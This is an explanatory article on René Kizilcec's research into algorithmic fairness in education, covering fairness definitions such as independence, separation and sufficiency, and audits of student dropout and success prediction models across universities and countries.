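# René Kizilcec on algorithmic fairness in education and predictive models

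## What Kizilcec and Lee mean by a fair educational algorithm

René Kizilcec has been an associate professor of information science at Cornell University since 2024. He studies how people learn with technology, particularly whether the models universities use to predict student success work worse for some groups of students than for others.

Analysts fit student-success models to the records of past students and use them to predict whether current students will complete a course, return for another year or earn a degree. Campus officials use the predictions in admissions and to decide who gets more intensive advising, according to *Auditing the Imputation Effect on Fairness of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education* (2021). Fleischman (2021) reported in *Testing AI fairness in predicting college dropout rate* that more and more universities were adopting such models to find likely dropouts.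 Kizilcec conceded in that article that the stakes differ from those in criminal justice or medicine, but said being marked as a likely dropout can matter a great deal to the student.

Kizilcec set out his general framework in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (Kizilcec and Lee, 2020), written with Hansol Lee, a colleague at Cornell. The paper applies definitions of fairness from law and computer science to schools and universities. It began as a preprint and became a chapter in a 2022 book on the ethics of AI in education. By fairness, Kizilcec and Lee mean the absence of bias and discrimination, and they set due process aside. A college that admitted students by random number generator would be using an arbitrary and unaccountable process, but it would not be discriminating in their sense.

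### Discrimination without intent

American antidiscrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact, and Kizilcec and Lee apply this distinction to algorithms. Disparate treatment means applying a rule that is not neutral with respect to a protected attribute, such as race or gender, on which the law prohibits discrimination. Their example is an admissions office that counts an applicant's race directly. They exempt holistic review, in which race could be one consideration among many, though the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, after the chapter came out. An office that ignores race can still have a disparate impact if it admits disproportionately few applicants from one racial group, and showing this requires no proof of intent.

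If an algorithm ranks applicants by predicted grades and places one racial group lower, Kizilcec and Lee class this as disparate impact, because the cause is almost always old patterns in the data or unforeseen effects of use, and rarely a programmer's decision. They add that even giving the algorithm race as an input is not disparate treatment unless someone meant to discriminate. This fits poorly with their own definition, under which an office that weighs race has already departed from a neutral rule. The point matters little to the rest of the chapter, since their measures all concern effects.

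Analysts have some choice in which groups to check. The legal lists include age, sex, race, religion and disability, but the chapter also cites studies that compared urban with rural students, and fast learners with slow ones. Kizilcec and Lee ask only that analysts name the groups in advance.

### Where bias enters

Kizilcec and Lee divide the making of an algorithm into measurement, model learning and action. They illustrate each step with an imagined college admissions system meant to predict which applicants will succeed.

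The measurement step requires a definition of success, such as college grade point average (GPA). GPA leaves out much of what a student might achieve, and poor access to study resources, biased graders and stereotype threat (the strain of possibly confirming a stereotype about one's group) can all lower the grades of disadvantaged students. The algorithm will learn the resulting correlation between disadvantage and lower grades, whatever its cause. The inputs have similar problems. Advanced Placement grades count against applicants whose high schools don't offer those courses, and SAT scores correlate strongly with family background. Sampling can also make an algorithm less accurate for some groups. The chapter cites work by Gardner and colleagues in which dropout models trained mostly on men were less accurate for women. Kizilcec and Lee consider the target the most influential of these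 choices because it alone determines what the algorithm optimises.

In model learning, software estimates the relation between inputs and target, and it will reproduce the bias in both unless someone intervenes. High overall accuracy can hide this bias. A model that predicts correctly for 90% of the students in a group that makes up nine tenths of the class, and for 60% of the rest, is still 87% accurate overall. This is the reason for the advice to compute accuracy separately for each group. Switching to another type of model does not reliably solve the problem, because in the studies the chapter reviews, the fairness of a given type varied between datasets and even between random splits of the same dataset.

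In the action step, someone uses the prediction. Admissions officers might read it alongside the application, or look only at applicants above a cutoff. An officer who distrusts the system may question its predictions when they contradict a stereotype and accept them when they fit it. Officers may also mistake correlation for cause. SAT scores predict college GPA, but a test-preparation course would not necessarily raise a student's GPA by the predicted amount. Low-income applicants tend to have lower SAT scores and college GPAs, so a college that relies on the prediction will turn them away more often, and its decisions will then affect the data for the next version of the model.

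Most formal measures of fairness apply only to the middle step, where the analyst can compare right and wrong predictions across groups. Judging the measurement or the action requires other information, such as what population the data ought to represent or how instructors respond to a flag. So a model can pass every test described below and still predict the wrong thing.

### Equality, equity and the gap between groups

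Kizilcec and Lee first describe fairness without a model, by looking at how an innovation changes an existing gap between groups. For example, a mathematics tutoring system might raise average scores in both an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. Suppose the averages start at 70 and 60, respectively.

- If both rise by 5 points, the gap stays at 10. This constant gap is what the authors call equality: everyone benefits the same amount.
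- If the disadvantaged group gains 10 points and the other 5, the gap closes to 5. This is equity, which requires a larger benefit for the group that started lower.
- If the gains are the other way round, the gap widens to 15, even though every average went up.

Most of the educational technology studies that Kizilcec and Lee cite found a widening gap between groups. They treat fairness as a matter of degree, and think some people would prefer a narrowing gap even if overall improvement is smaller. They also warn that averages can hide large differences within a group.

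The three scenarios assume that the innovation is "beneficial in general". *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021), a critique of fairness research in educational AI, objects that this assumption reduces fairness to sharing out the benefit and leaves out questions such as whether a university should allocate support by automated prediction at all. The objection is partly right. Kizilcec and Lee do ask what counts as a beneficial impact, warn against treating the status quo as fixed, and say that an innovation which leaves the disadvantaged group no better off is less fair than any of the three scenarios. But their statistical measures take the prediction task as given, so they offer a university no grounds for abandoning it.

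### The measures, applied to dropout prediction

Kizilcec and Lee give their formal definitions using a model that predicts who will drop out of a course. Let Y = 1 if a student drops out, let D = 1 if the model flags the student as a likely dropout, and let G be the student's group, here men or women. The model estimates each student's probability of dropping out and flags everyone above a threshold.

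**Independence**, also known as demographic parity, requires the model to flag each group at the same rate:

Pr(D = 1 | G = men) = Pr(D = 1 | G = women)

Under one definition of fairness, a model that predicts dropout must flag 30% of the women if it flags 30% of the men. Kizilcec and Lee see this as matching a long-term goal of men and women persisting equally. The definition's weakness is that it ignores who actually drops out. If more women leave in the first week because they sign up for extra courses to find the best fit, a sensible prediction should reflect that.

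**Separation** brings in the true outcome. It requires two equalities:

Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = men) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = women)

Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = men) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = women)

The first line compares recall, the share of real dropouts that the model finds. On its own it is known as equality of opportunity. The second compares the false positive rate, the share of students who would have stayed but get a flag anyway. Both matter in a classroom. If recall is lower for women, struggling women miss out on help that struggling men receive. If the false positive rate is higher for women, instructors may lower their expectations of women who were doing fine, and their work may suffer for it. (The labels depend on what the analyst predicts. *Inside the Black Box* (2023), a study of bias in college-success models, treats earning a degree as the positive outcome, so a false positive there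 is a struggling student whom the model overlooked.)

Kizilcec and Lee find two weaknesses in separation. A model usually needs a different threshold for each group to achieve it, so it treats students with the same predicted risk differently depending on their group. Unequal error rates may also result from different distributions of risk in the two groups rather than from a fault in the algorithm.

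**Sufficiency** turns the condition around and asks what a flag means:

Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = men) = Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = women)

This is equal precision, which means that the same share of flagged students in each group really drops out. Full sufficiency also requires the same share of unflagged students in each group to drop out, a condition the chapter's formula omits. Kizilcec and Lee show how little equal precision guarantees. Suppose 25% of men and 50% of women drop out. A model could flag every man and only four women, one of whom drops out, and its precision would be 25% for both groups. All the men would get extra help, and nearly all the women who needed it would get none. Even full sufficiency permits an arbitrarily large disparity between groups, as Yeom and Tschantz (2018) proved in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*.

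Two further definitions apply to individual students. **Individual fairness** requires similar predictions for similar students. If students are compared on academic preparedness, two equally prepared students should not receive dropout probabilities of 70% and 30%. This definition depends on how experts measure similarity, and that measure can itself be unfair. **Counterfactual fairness** requires that a student would have received the same prediction had they belonged to the other group. This is hard to determine from records alone, especially when the data contain no comparable student of the other sex.

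The chapter describes the counterfactual test as "keeping all other features constant", which is also too easy to satisfy, since any model that doesn't use gender as an input would pass. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the formal definition, in which changing someone's group also changes whatever the group influences, such as earlier course choices. The chapter considers leaving out protected attributes, or fairness through unawareness, a weak safeguard because other inputs can stand in for them.

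### Which measures can hold together

Kizilcec and Lee write that, outside unrealistic scenarios, "any two notions of statistical fairness cannot be satisfied simultaneously", so one has to take priority. This is true for some versions of the measures but not for others.

In an invented example, 25 of 100 men and 40 of 80 women drop out. The base rates, the share of each group that actually drops out, are therefore 25% for men and 50% for women. The model has 60% recall and 60% precision for both groups.

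| Illustration | Men (100) | Women (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Dropouts with a flag | 15 | 24 |
| Dropouts without a flag | 10 | 16 |
| Other students with a flag | 10 | 16 |
| Other students without a flag | 65 | 24 |

The model treats men and women identically by two measures. But among students who would have stayed, it flags 10 of the 75 men (13.3%) and 16 of the 40 women (40%), so these women are three times as likely as these men to be flagged as at risk of dropping out.

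No adjustment could avoid this while recall and precision stay equal at 60%. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of scores that predict reoffending, derived the relation between the quantities. With p for the base rate:

False positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

For the men this gives 1/3 × 2/3 × 0.6, or 13.3%. For the women the first factor is 1 instead of 1/3, and the result is 40%. Separation and equal precision therefore cannot both hold when base rates differ, except in the degenerate cases where a model never flags anyone wrongly or finds no dropouts.

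The chapter's claim holds for the full versions of the measures. Full sufficiency is compatible with full separation only if base rates are equal or the model is perfect, and with demographic parity only if base rates are equal. Demographic parity is compatible with full separation only if base rates are equal or the predictor is useless, as *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) explains.

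The claim is too strong for the weaker forms. The same 180 students can satisfy any two of demographic parity, equal recall and equal precision:

| Illustration: what is equal | Share flagged (men, women) | Recall (men, women) | Precision (men, women) | False positive rate (men, women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and precision | 25%, 50% | 60%, 60% | 60%, 60% | 13.3%, 40% |
| Share flagged and recall | 40%, 40% | 60%, 60% | 37.5%, 75% | 33.3%, 20% |
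| Share flagged and precision | 25%, 25% | 60%, 30% | 60%, 60% | 13.3%, 20% |

The three cannot all hold at once when base rates differ, because the share of a group that the model flags equals recall times base rate, divided by precision. If recall and precision are the same for both groups, the shares must then differ, unless recall is zero. Defrance and De Bie (2023) reached the same result in *Maximal Fairness*, in a survey of seven common measures. They found that any two measures could hold together, but only five of the 35 sets of three could, and no set of four could.

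A possible combination may still be useless, though. Defrance and De Bie also count demographic parity with full separation as possible, but their equations allow it only when the model flags future dropouts and everyone else at the same rate, which makes its predictions no better than chance. Even a useful combination can leave one group with much lower recall, as in the last row of the table, where women's recall is half of men's. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) states more generally that demographic parity and equal precision together force recall very low in one group when base rates are far apart.

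That last row also shows a slip in the chapter. Kizilcec and Lee define sufficiency using only the formula for equal precision, so independence and sufficiency can both hold under their definitions.

The impossibility matters more in practice when the difference in base rates is larger. Bell and Bynum (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, showed that many models can come close to equal recall, false positive rate and precision at once, even with a moderate difference in base rates, if a small margin of error is allowed. Chouldechova's formula makes this plausible. If 30% of the women had dropped out instead of 50%, their false positive rate would have been 17.1%, less than four points above the men's. With the example's original 25-point gap in base rates, the false positive rates are much further apart.

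### Choosing a measure

Kizilcec and Lee choose a fairness criterion first by what happens to a student after the model flags them, such as academic probation or a personal tutor. They consider independence more appropriate where students start on equal terms or where the action has negative consequences for the student. Separation and sufficiency, in their view, suit the allocation of extra help, because the aim is to find the students who will drop out. Dunkelau and Duong (2022), in *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, choose separation for allocating help. They point out that students did not apply for the intervention, so the good result is a flag for a student in trouble and no flag for anyone else, and separation checks both.

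In the first row of the table, a tutoring office might accept the women's false positive rate of 40%. The false positives take up tutors' time and perhaps cause some stigma, but equal shares of struggling men and women get help. If the flag means probation, 16 women who would have stayed anyway are penalized. Independence is a poor remedy. The model satisfies it in the second row by flagging 40% of each group, but this puts a third of the men who would have stayed on probation, compared with a fifth of the women. *Machine learning fairness notions* recommends equal false positive rates when a positive prediction is bad for the person who receives it. That seems the better guide for probation because it compares the harm directly.

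The second guide is whether observed grades reflect ability. Kizilcec and Lee draw here on *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016), which separates what a decision-maker would like to know, such as an applicant's potential, from what the records contain, such as an SAT score. Nobody can observe potential directly, so the decision-maker has to assume something about it. Under the worldview "what you see is what you get", scores and grades accurately reflect ability. Under "we're all equal", groups do not differ in ability, and gaps in scores come from things like school quality. Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which groups may differ but the college should decide as if they did not, because the differences are outside the applicants' control.

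They proved that each worldview supports a different kind of procedure. Treating people with similar records similarly is fair if the records are accurate, while giving groups similar decisions overall is non-discriminatory if the groups are equal. Each procedure fails under the other assumption.

From this Kizilcec and Lee conclude that only individual fairness suits "what you see is what you get" and only group fairness suits "we're all equal". That is too broad, because the group procedures in the proof are forms of demographic parity. Separation is also a group measure, and Yeom and Tschantz found that it suits "what you see is what you get". Under that assumption, a model that satisfies separation does not enlarge the real difference between groups. The same is true of demographic parity under "we're all equal".

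Dunkelau and Duong apply the first worldview to student prediction. They grant that grading is biased, but argue that once the grades exist, final GPA follows from them. This shows that a model can predict final GPA accurately, but not that GPA measures what the university cares about, which Kizilcec and Lee's account of GPA gives reasons to doubt. Dropout is easier to define, since a student either leaves or does not, though the reasons may have as much to do with money as with ability.

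Yeom and Tschantz think neither worldview is likely to be true in practice. They propose a family of intermediate worldviews, with a parameter for how biased the observed data are against a group. To set that parameter, a university would have to estimate how much of the gap between its men and women is real, which it cannot determine from its student records alone.

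## Audits of prediction models built on student records

Researchers can use student records to audit a prediction model by running it on students whose outcomes they already know and comparing its errors across groups. This is a narrower task than determining how much of a gap between groups is real, which can't be done from student records. Kizilcec took part in three such audits between 2020 and 2023. The first covered one university, the second covered 65 countries, and the third covered four universities that could not share their data with each other.

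### One university and two thresholds

Lee and Kizilcec (2020), in *Evaluation of Fairness Trade-offs in Predicting Student Success*, audited a model that predicted whether a student would earn the median grade or better in a course. Their data were 5,443 records from six required courses in one major at a US research university. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, run with the software's default settings. Its inputs included earlier grades, test scores, gender and racial-ethnic group. They tested it on about 1,200 records from the last semester, spring 2019, after training it on the earlier semesters, starting in fall 2014.

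They compared Asian and White students with underrepresented minority (URM) students, a group that included Black, Hispanic, American Indian, Pacific Islander and multicultural students. Success is the positive outcome, so recall is the share of successful students whom the model predicts will succeed.

| Measure | URM, one threshold | Asian and White, one threshold | URM, group threshold | Asian and White, group threshold |
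|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Recall | 0.649 | 0.851 | 0.761 | 0.762 |
| Precision | 0.770 | 0.787 | 0.767 | 0.835 |
| Share predicted to succeed | 0.473 | 0.754 | 0.556 | 0.636 |
| Accuracy | 0.695 | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.729 |
| False positive rate (calculated from the rows above) | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the model missed 35% of the underrepresented minority students who went on to succeed, compared with 15% of the successful Asian and White students. Precision was nearly equal, so a prediction of success was about as reliable for either group. Lee and Kizilcec explain this pattern by citing earlier theoretical work, which found that training without a fairness constraint tends to produce predictions that mean the same thing in every group.

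Lee and Kizilcec do not report false positive rates, but these can be calculated from the paper's other figures. Among students who finished below the median, the model wrongly predicted success for 53% of Asian and White students and 25% of URM students. If the department offered tutoring to everyone with a negative prediction, it would overlook struggling Asian and White students more often than struggling URM students. If it used the same predictions to keep students out of an advanced course, it would wrongly exclude about a third of the successful URM students.

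Lee and Kizilcec gave each group its own threshold to close the recall gap. They lowered the threshold for URM students to 0.46, so the model predicted success for more of them, and raised the threshold for Asian and White students to 0.59. The Asian and White students who lost a prediction of success had the lowest scores among those predicted to succeed, so precision rose for that group. Precision for URM students hardly changed, and the precision gap widened from 0.017 to 0.068. Lee and Kizilcec call this a reasonable trade because URM students did not lose precision. Separate thresholds for men and women likewise eliminated a recall gap of 0.105 and widened the precision gap from 0.052 to 0.087.

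They explain the wider precision gap with the impossibility results. Those results apply here only because the new thresholds also brought the false positive rates close together and because the two groups succeeded at different rates, which the figures imply were 56% for URM students and 70% for the others.

Lee and Kizilcec chose the thresholds using the same semester they used for testing, so the recall gap was bound to close. To find out whether 0.46 and 0.59 would work for future students, they would have had to apply those thresholds to a later semester. The adjustment's drawback is also uncertain, because the precision gap of 0.068 was statistically significant only at the 10% level.

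Lee and Kizilcec conclude that group thresholds may be unfair, a weakness they also find in separation. Under these thresholds, a student with an estimated 50% chance of success gets a positive prediction if she is Hispanic and a negative one if she is White. This objection is persuasive where a positive prediction brings a reward, such as a place in an honors program. It is weaker where a negative prediction brings help, such as a call from an adviser, because the stricter standard for Asian and White students means more of them get that help.

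### A US model in 65 countries

Lee and Kizilcec tested their model at the university that had supplied its training data. In *On the limits of algorithmic prediction across the globe*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021), including Kizilcec, tested a model outside the population it was trained on. They used the 2015 round of PISA, an international survey that combines a science test with questions about students' families, schools and attitudes. They trained a random forest on data from 5,712 American students to identify the top tenth in science, then applied it to 459,842 students in 65 countries to identify the top tenth in each country.

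Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of other students whom the model correctly leaves out. A model that picked no one would classify 90% of students correctly, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

The US model was 71.6% accurate on American students who were not in its training data. In other countries its accuracy averaged 60.2%, ranging from 74% in Sweden to 50% in Indonesia. Accuracy was generally lower in countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of health, education and income (r = 0.86). In Indonesia, Vietnam and Moldova, the least developed countries in the data, the model did no better than chance.

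Li and colleagues ruled out the possibility that achievement is harder to predict in poorer countries by training a separate model in each country. These local models were much more accurate than the American one, and their accuracy was unrelated to national development (r = −0.01). The decline also appeared in measures that don't depend on a threshold, so a badly placed threshold doesn't fully explain it.

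The predictors of achievement differ between countries. Personal aspiration and enjoyment of science were strong predictors in the US and weaker ones in less developed countries, where it mattered more whether students ate dinner or could use computers for scientific simulations. These are correlations, so they don't show what would raise scores. Some of the loss may also come from the researchers' decision to fill in missing answers with American medians. They assumed that a country borrowing a foreign model would have no statistics of its own, which is realistic, but a country with even basic local statistics might do better than these results suggest.

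### Four universities without shared data

A university that lacks the records or staff to build a prediction model may want to use one from another university. Gardner, Yu and colleagues (2023), including Kizilcec, tested whether this works among four US public universities in *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models*. Privacy law makes it hard for universities to share student records, so each one trained models on its own data and shared only the fitted weights. Agreeing on a common data format took a year. The models predicted whether a first-year student would enroll at the same university the following fall. The researchers trained them on students from before fall 2019 and tested them on half of the students who entered that fall.

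They compared a local model with three ways of borrowing:

- **Direct transfer** applies one university's model at another university unchanged.
- **Voting transfer** averages the probabilities from the other three universities' models. The receiving university needs no past data of its own.
- **Stacked transfer** trains a new model on the receiving university's records and adds the predictions of all four universities' models as inputs.

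Each university had one local model, three direct transfers, one voting model and one stacked model, which makes 24 schemes in all.

The researchers evaluated the models by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random student who has the outcome above a random student who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. As in the PISA study, accuracy would have been a poor measure, because 98% of students returned at one of the universities. To measure fairness, the researchers introduced the **AUC gap**, the largest difference in AUC between any two groups of students. They compared four groups: URM women, URM men, other women and other men.

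| University | Students who returned | Change in AUC from local to voting (standard error) | AUC gap, local (standard error) | AUC gap, voting (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | −0.022 (0.016) | 0.140 (0.032) | 0.122 (0.034) |
| B | 57% | +0.025 (0.062) | 0.311 (0.096) | 0.255 (0.102) |
| C | 94% | −0.050 (0.030) | 0.121 (0.058) | 0.083 (0.068) |
| D | 98% | +0.003 (0.066) | 0.321 (0.112) | 0.364 (0.115) |

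Directly transferred models often performed as well as the local model, but at University C the models from A and B scored 0.094 and 0.079 lower in AUC. The voting method did not differ significantly from the local model in AUC or AUC gap at any university, and stacking brought no further benefit. Gardner and colleagues conclude that a university with no historical data could use the voting method without reducing fairness.

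The results don't establish that the voting model is as good as a local one, because the standard errors are large. At University C, the 95% confidence interval for the change in AUC runs from a loss of about 0.11 to a gain of 0.01, so voting may well be worse there. The intervals at B and D are even wider. The results are still good news for a university that has no alternative.

The contrast with the PISA study probably arises because the populations in that study differed more. The four American public universities keep similar records for similar reasons, while what predicts achievement in the US may matter little in Indonesia. But models do not always transfer well even within higher education. *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* (2026), a study of models based on students' online activity, found that the models performed worse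 when moved to courses with different pacing, incentives or base rates.

### Groups within groups

Most audits check one attribute at a time. Gardner and colleagues checked combinations of sex and URM status, which is known as an intersectional audit. When they repeated the analysis for each attribute separately, the gaps were considerably smaller. If a model ranks URM women well and other women badly, the figure for all women falls between the two and hides the difference.

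Women outside the URM category had the lowest AUC in 17 of the 24 schemes. In the first audit, by contrast, URM students and men had the lower recall. The studies predicted different outcomes and used different measures. AUC depends on how well a model ranks students within a group, while recall at a fixed threshold also depends on how high the group's scores are overall. A group with high scores can have high recall even if the model ranks its members poorly.

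The AUC gap was significantly different from zero in 20 of the 24 schemes, but that count overstates the evidence for two reasons. The six schemes at each university share the same test students, so there are four samples rather than 24. The AUC gap is also the difference between the best and worst of four groups, which will almost never be exactly zero, even for a model that works equally well for everyone. Borchers and Baker found a similar problem with a related measure in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024), where chance alone can make a model look biased in small samples. The gap at University A is more than four times its standard error, so it is hard to explain by chance, but the gap at University C could easily be noise.

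### Two different trade-offs

The title of Lee and Kizilcec's paper refers to trade-offs between fairness measures. When the researchers equalised recall between underrepresented minority (URM) students and others, precision became less equal. Accuracy rose by about four points for URM students and fell by less than one for the others. A university could face a trade-off between fairness measures without facing one between fairness and accuracy, or the reverse. The impossibility results do not settle whether a fairer model must be less accurate, which depends on the data and the method.

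Gardner and colleagues tested for a trade-off between fairness and accuracy by checking whether models with a higher AUC also had a larger AUC gap. After accounting for the university and the type of transfer, they found no association (p = 0.73). Because the study covered only four universities, this is weak evidence that no association exists. The result suggests that a university can look for a more accurate model without expecting it to be less fair. However, none of the models had been adjusted to make predictions more equal across groups, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a university would lose by making that adjustment.

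Denisa Gándara and colleagues tested that directly in *Inside the Black Box*. They used a national survey that followed 15,244 American tenth-graders from 2002, and predicted which of those who went to a four-year college would earn a bachelor's degree. Their random forest wrongly predicted failure for 19% of Black and 21% of Hispanic students who graduated, compared with 12% of White and 6% of Asian graduates. Among students who did not graduate, it wrongly predicted success for 65% of White and 73% of Asian students, but only 33% of Black and 28% of Hispanic students. Lee and Kizilcec's figures imply the same pattern at their single university.

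They then tried four methods of reducing bias:

- Reweighting, which gives more weight in training to successful students from disadvantaged groups, made little difference. They infer that a shortage of such students in the data is not a main cause of the bias.
- A "disparate impact remover", which alters the other inputs so that they reveal less about race, helped Black students in particular.
- Exponentiated gradient reduction, which builds a fairness constraint into training, worked best.
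- A "meta fair classifier", which also acts during training, reduced the differences in error rates but not the difference in how often each group got a positive prediction.

None of the methods eliminated the gaps. Accuracy fell by only one or two points, except with the meta classifier, which raised it by 10 to 17 points. That gain is strangely large for a method that adds a constraint, and it may have more to do with the baseline model than with fairness.

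Gándara and colleagues left out methods that change predictions after training, which would include group thresholds, because they considered them less effective and more controversial in education. Opoku, Pei and Xing (2025), in *Unveiling Accuracy-Fairness Trade-Offs*, tested one such method and three that act on the training data. They predicted whether 25,690 students at the Open University in Britain would pass their courses, and compared recall by gender, age, disability and neighborhood deprivation. Reweighting and the disparate impact remover reduced the gaps with little loss of balanced accuracy, and Opoku and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness is "not always inevitable". The method that changed predictions after training did worst, with lower accuracy and larger recall gaps than the other methods for age, deprivation and disability.

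This counts only slightly against Lee and Kizilcec's thresholds, because Opoku and colleagues used a more complicated procedure that changes the scores themselves. Their choice of measure is also a problem, because they justify equal recall by the need to find struggling students in every group but treat passing as the positive outcome. Equal recall then means that the model correctly identifies the same share of future passers in each group, and it could still miss far more struggling students in one group than in another.

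In both studies, modest corrections led to little loss of accuracy, which makes it hard to defend a biased model on the grounds that any correction would ruin its accuracy. Neither study shows how much accuracy would be lost under full equality, since the methods did not achieve it.

### What an audit can miss

An audit that finds no significant difference may have tested too few students. Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated audits in which he knew the true difference between two groups. He measured bias by the area between the groups' ROC curves, which plot recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. With 1,000 test students split evenly between the groups, an audit had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true areas under the curves (AUCs) were at least 0.1 apart. Detecting a difference of 0.05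 often required well over 2,000 students. When one group or one outcome made up 90% of the data, even 2,000 students were too few to detect a difference of 0.1 reliably.

Real audits often resemble the harder cases, because few students drop out of most selective universities and some groups are small. Intersectional audits make the problem worse by dividing students into even smaller groups. Borchers suggests pooling data from several institutions, but this is difficult for the same privacy reasons that led Gardner and colleagues to share only model weights.

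A larger sample doesn't help if the measure doesn't reflect the error that matters. Two groups can have equal AUC but very different error rates once the university picks a threshold for stepping in. For example, subtracting 0.1 from every woman's predicted chance of returning would not change the ranking among women, so their AUC and the AUC gap would stay the same, but many more women would fall below the threshold.

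In *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, Bird, Castleman and Song (2023) found how much the threshold for offering help can matter. They tested a model of degree completion on the records of more than 62,000 students at Virginia's community colleges, so sample size was not an issue. The AUC was only 1.5% lower for Black students than for White students. But Black students were less likely to succeed than White students with the same score, so some Black students would miss out on help that went to White students at lower risk. This bias was almost four times as large when the colleges helped the lowest-scoring tenth of students as when they helped the lower half.

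The direction of the bias also depended on the measure. In a second model, which predicted course completion, 47.2% of the Black students and 53.8% of the White students in the lowest-scoring 30% completed the course. By that comparison, the model was too optimistic about Black students. But it also correctly identified a larger share of non-completers among Black students than among White students, and researchers had earlier interpreted such error rates as showing that models were too pessimistic about Black students. Bird and colleagues prefer the comparison at equal scores because it concerns the students on the margin of getting help. This makes sense for allocating tutors, though a college worried about stigma might care more about how many successful Black students it wrongly flags.

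The same weakness affects borrowed models. At University B, 57% of students returned, but the voting model there averaged predictions from models built at universities where 80% to 98% did. Its probabilities could easily be too high, and AUC would not show this. *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* reports that rescaling the probabilities helped when institutions had similar base rates but could not fully correct for large differences in them. Even if a university could rank its students with a borrowed model without any local outcomes, it would need some to set a sensible threshold.

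Finally, every audit treats the recorded outcome as correct. Gardner and colleagues count a student as lost if she does not enroll at the same university the next fall, so they don't distinguish students who transfer to a better college from those who give up on higher education. Lee and Kizilcec predict grades, and they note in their chapter on fairness that biased graders can lower them. No measure in their table would reveal this bias. A university would have to check the grading itself, for instance by having instructors mark the same work without names.

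## Studies that add or remove demographic inputs

An audit can show that a model makes more errors for one group of students, but not whether its demographic inputs contribute to those errors. To find out, researchers train the same model with and without those inputs and compare the results. Kizilcec has taken part in three such studies. The inputs made almost no difference to predictions of dropout, but a large difference to predictions of college admission.

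### Dropout prediction with and without protected attributes

Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021), in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, used the records of 93,457 residential students and 24,198 fully online students at one large US public university. Their models used the data the university had at the end of a student's first fall term to predict whether the student would leave by the next fall. About 17% of the residential students and 41% of the online students left.

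The AWARE model had 58 inputs, including four protected attributes: gender, URM status, first-generation college status and high financial need. The BLIND model left out those four and kept the rest, such as high school GPA, test scores and first-term grades. It also kept age, although Yu and colleagues list age as a protected trait. They trained both models on earlier cohorts and tested them on the students who entered in fall 2018.

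| Gradient boosted trees | Online, AWARE | Online, BLIND | Residential, AWARE | Residential, BLIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.8% | 75.6% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| Recall | 67.3% | 67.1% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| False positive rate | 17.6% | 17.7% | 10.9% | 10.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and a simpler logistic regression gave similar results. The 0.2-point gap in online accuracy amounts to about 14 of the 6,939 students in the test. Neither residential model was very good, since predicting that every student would return would have been right 83.1% of the time.

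The gaps between groups did not change significantly either. Among residential students, both models performed unequally on all four attributes, especially in recall. Yu and colleagues tested for changes by checking whether confidence intervals overlapped. Because both models scored the same students, a paired comparison might have found small changes that this test missed.

Yu and colleagues tested two explanations for the lack of effect. The first is that the attributes barely predict who drops out. A regression predicting dropout from the four attributes and all their combinations had an adjusted R² of 0.006, where 0 means it does no better than giving every student the same risk. The second is that the remaining inputs already reveal the attributes. This held only for gender, which the BLIND inputs predicted with an R² of 0.159 for online students and 0.187 for residential students. The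 first explanation therefore accounts for most of the lack of effect, but they acknowledge that the attributes could matter more at universities where dropout differs more between groups.

### Who moves on the risk list

Adding the attributes did change how the models ranked students by risk. In the table, a positive number means that a group moved up the ranking, toward higher risk.

| Groups compared | Dropout rates | Average change in rank |
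|---|---|---|
| Online: men, women | 49.5%, 40.7% | −88, +51 |
| Online: URM, other | 46.6%, 42.4% | −1, +1 |
| Online: first-generation, other | 43.7%, 44.1% | +19, −14 |
| Online: high need, low need | 45.8%, 40.5% | −60, +105 |
| Residential: men, women | 15.6%, 14.0% | −15, +16 |
| Residential: URM, other | 16.8%, 13.7% | −23, +13 |
| Residential: first-generation, other | 17.9%, 13.5% | −62, +27 |
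| Residential: high need, low need | 17.0%, 12.8% | −7, +7 |

In every pair, the group with the higher dropout rate moved down relative to the other, although the shift for online URM students was negligible. Yu and colleagues add that the shift was larger where the dropout gap was larger, but the table supports this only loosely. Among residential students, financial need had the second-largest dropout gap but the smallest shift.

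It may seem odd that telling a model about a high-dropout group lowers that group's risk. The reason is that the model estimates what an attribute adds once it knows a student's grades and other records, and this can differ from the raw association. An invented example shows how:

| Illustration | Dropouts with low grades | Dropouts with high grades | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation students (100) | 21 of 60 (35%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | 23% |
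| Other students (100) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 16% |

First-generation students drop out more often overall because more of them have low grades. Among students with the same grades, though, they are more likely to stay. A model that uses only grades predicts a 36% dropout risk for every student with low grades. A model that also uses first-generation status predicts 35% for the first-generation students in that group and 40% for the others, so adding the status lowers the predicted risk for first-generation students.

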